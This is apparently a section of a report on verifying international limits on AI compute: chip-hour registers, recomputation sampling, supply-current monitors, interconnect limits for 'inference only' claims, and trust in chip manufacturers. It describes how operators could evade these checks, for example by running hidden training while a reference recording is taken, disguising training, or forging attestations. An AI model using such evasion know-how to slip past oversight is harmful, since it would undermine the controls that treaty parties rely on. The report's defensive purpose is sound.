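### Accounting for the chips

The usual remedy is for each company to disclose how much compute it has and how it uses that compute, in a form that others can verify. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and how it is divided between training and inference (running a finished model), among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future.

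Scher and Thiergart describe how such accounting could work. A data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the verifier reruns a sample of the declared jobs in another data center that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. In Gloria Z's example, the threshold corresponds to about 278,000 chip-hours, and the data center has 87.6 million in a year. The operator also has to prove that chips declared idle really were idle, because if they stood idle 10 percent of the time, those hours would be enough to reach the threshold more than 30 times.

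Recomputation tests whether the declared jobs are genuine. If one declared job in 100 were false, the verifier would have to rerun 299 randomly chosen jobs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false job. The verifier also needs to measure each job's computing use with an error well below 1 percent, because small errors across the whole register could add up to more than the threshold.

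Bob won't want to send his training data to another company's building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) proposes a neutral data center that both sides build, guard and monitor. While Bob's chips run, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments to their data, like FlashProve's commitment to a model's weights. Later, Bob sends the data itself to the neutral data center, where the commitments prove that he hasn't altered it. Alice's secret tests run there, and only the results leave.

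Bob has to trust those tests too, since a test could secretly collect something other than what Alice says it collects. Harack and colleagues therefore call for meta-evaluations, which would show that a private test does what its owner says it does, without revealing the test's questions. They admit that meta-evaluations may never be perfect.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that it isn't enough to verify only aggregates, such as the total compute used to train a model or the split between training and inference. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors pick out the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are research into new capabilities. This would again require judgment, because somebody would have to decide what counts as such research.

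### Measuring the electric current

Inspectors could also check a register against physical measurements such as electricity use, because a chip draws current differently when it trains a model, answers prompts or sits idle. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying a chip's work from its power use would probably be difficult if a government was trying to hide something, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

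*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports more encouraging results. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current supplied to a graphics processor, using a coil that measures current from outside the cable. A statistical model was trained on the current during permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different, so it didn't need examples of forbidden training.

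The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short segments of recording that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in another test, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Because the test had only 188 episodes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.6 percent for episodes of that kind, and higher for disguises that the study didn't try.

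False alarms may be a bigger problem in a large data center. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 10,000 graphics processors had its own monitor with the same rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too little data to estimate the rate well. But even if the true rate were 40 times lower, inspectors would still receive about 28 an hour.

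The method also depends on a reference recording that covers permitted activity and nothing else. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of declared idle time, which made the mistake obvious. A corrupt reference is more dangerous because if the operator runs training while inspectors record supposedly permitted work, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors can measure the current without the operator's help, but they need another way to confirm what the chips were doing during the recording.

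### Whether anyone can verify "inference only"

A company might claim that a group of chips only runs finished models. MIRI notes that most chips used to run AI can also train it, so governments that ban large training runs need a way to check this claim. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives this claim as an example of what verification technology could prove. Amodo has built prototypes of such technology, so it has an interest in that being true.

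One promising check uses the connections between chips. To answer a question, a group of chips has to receive a prompt and send back a reply, which is only a few kilobytes for a thousand tokens. To take part in a larger training run, the group must also exchange updates to the model's weights. A full set of updates is 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion two-byte weights. Scher and Thiergart describe, as an example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else, which could carry replies but not updates. Inspectors would need access to the site but not to any code.

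MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which interconnect limits distinguished training from inference. These limits reveal less than network taps, which copy the traffic between chips and analyze its content. Engineers have built prototypes of both.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more cautious and discusses several additional restrictions. It estimates that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to work around it, if they could at all. Rapid AI-driven research could shorten that time. In this view, even a temporary barrier is useful because governments could spend the year developing stronger verification.

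Even a perfect check of "inference only" might not enforce the rule the parties care about. AI agents that do research run on finished models, so a data center full of them would pass the check. AI Frontiers therefore suggests that inspectors also monitor how much compute a developer allocates to internal inference, and limit how long agents may work on their own.

### When the audited company owns the machines

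The confidential services that companies sell today protect a customer from a dishonest host. When Alice audits Bob, Bob is often the host. If a government backs him, he may also have influence over the company that made the chips.

| Situation | What a cheater might control | What the other side has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral host audits two rival companies | The model and files it submits | The host and the chip manufacturer |
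| A company hosts its own audit | Also the machines, the building and the host's software | The chip manufacturer and inspections of the site |
| A government supports the audited company | Possibly also the chip manufacturer | Hardware that both sides have checked or built together |

Which secrets are at risk depends on who owns the machines. If the enclave is on Bob's premises, a leak mainly threatens Alice's test questions, because Bob already has his own weights. But if he uses his unlimited access to the machines to forge an attestation report, the audit is worthless, because the signed score could come from any model or from no model at all.

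The manufacturer certifies a chip's signing keys, so even a sound chip would be useless as evidence if someone had influence over the manufacturer. Gloria Z thinks a treaty that relied only on manufacturers in one country would likely be unacceptable. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the complete structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. New security features in such chips would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware.

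Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices placed around the AI chips, for example in the network equipment. Such devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together in an older factory or test them thoroughly afterwards. This might take only several months with focused effort. They suggest using these devices alongside the security features in existing chips, so that a cheater would have to defeat two systems with different makers.

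The standard can be lower for competition between companies. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it "might be foolhardy" to rely on it against a serious effort by the United States or China. Scher and Thiergart also warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced governments. Alice therefore has to decide whether she is checking on a company or on a state that might spend billions to defeat the protections.

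Some checks require no trust in chips. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including whistleblower programs, interviews with employees and the work of intelligence agencies. The other three are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure power use and the like. Whistleblower programs are simple and could start soon, but they work only if enough people know about a violation and at least one is willing to report it.

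### How the main studies compare

All four of the broad studies are hopeful about verification in the long run and doubtful about the technology available when their authors wrote.

| Study | What could work soon | Main obstacle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programs | Most technical methods need years of research | Governments could probably verify many agreements, given strong political will |
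| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Agreements to share or pool resources | Nobody can yet make credible claims about what data centers compute | Rules for data centers become verifiable after about five years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Methods that rely on people | Cheaters could probably get around the chips, taps and sensors | Six largely independent layers could eventually verify large-scale use |
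| Gloria Z (2026) | Audits of commercial services that already use enclaves | Undeclared compute and trust in chip manufacturers | Enclaves are worth building on, with open hardware designs |

These four studies are less independent than usual, because Aaron Scher co-wrote two of them and advised Gloria Z on a third, and Miles Brundage co-wrote the Harack and Baker reports. Their agreement that current hardware is inadequate against governments is still convincing because it matches the published attacks, but their optimism about the next few years has been tested less.

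Scher and Thiergart differ most from Harack and colleagues on what can make up for weak technology. Scher and Thiergart rely on access, because inspectors who can enter a data center, count the chips and install cameras can often do without sophisticated hardware. Harack and colleagues assume that governments will use AI for military and intelligence work and won't want inspectors to see that work, so they rely more on the neutral data center and on commitments. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, which would mean inspecting far more buildings.

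Gloria Z argues that companies already want to prove to customers that they can't read customers' prompts, so an auditor could reuse much of the same technology without forcing developers to build anything new. This is plausible for checking software, where a company and a treaty inspector want the same thing. But Gloria Z also points out that a company gains little by protecting its service against the most powerful attackers. It gains even less by accounting for every chip it owns, which no customer has asked for, so the governments or rivals that want this proof would probably have to pay for it.
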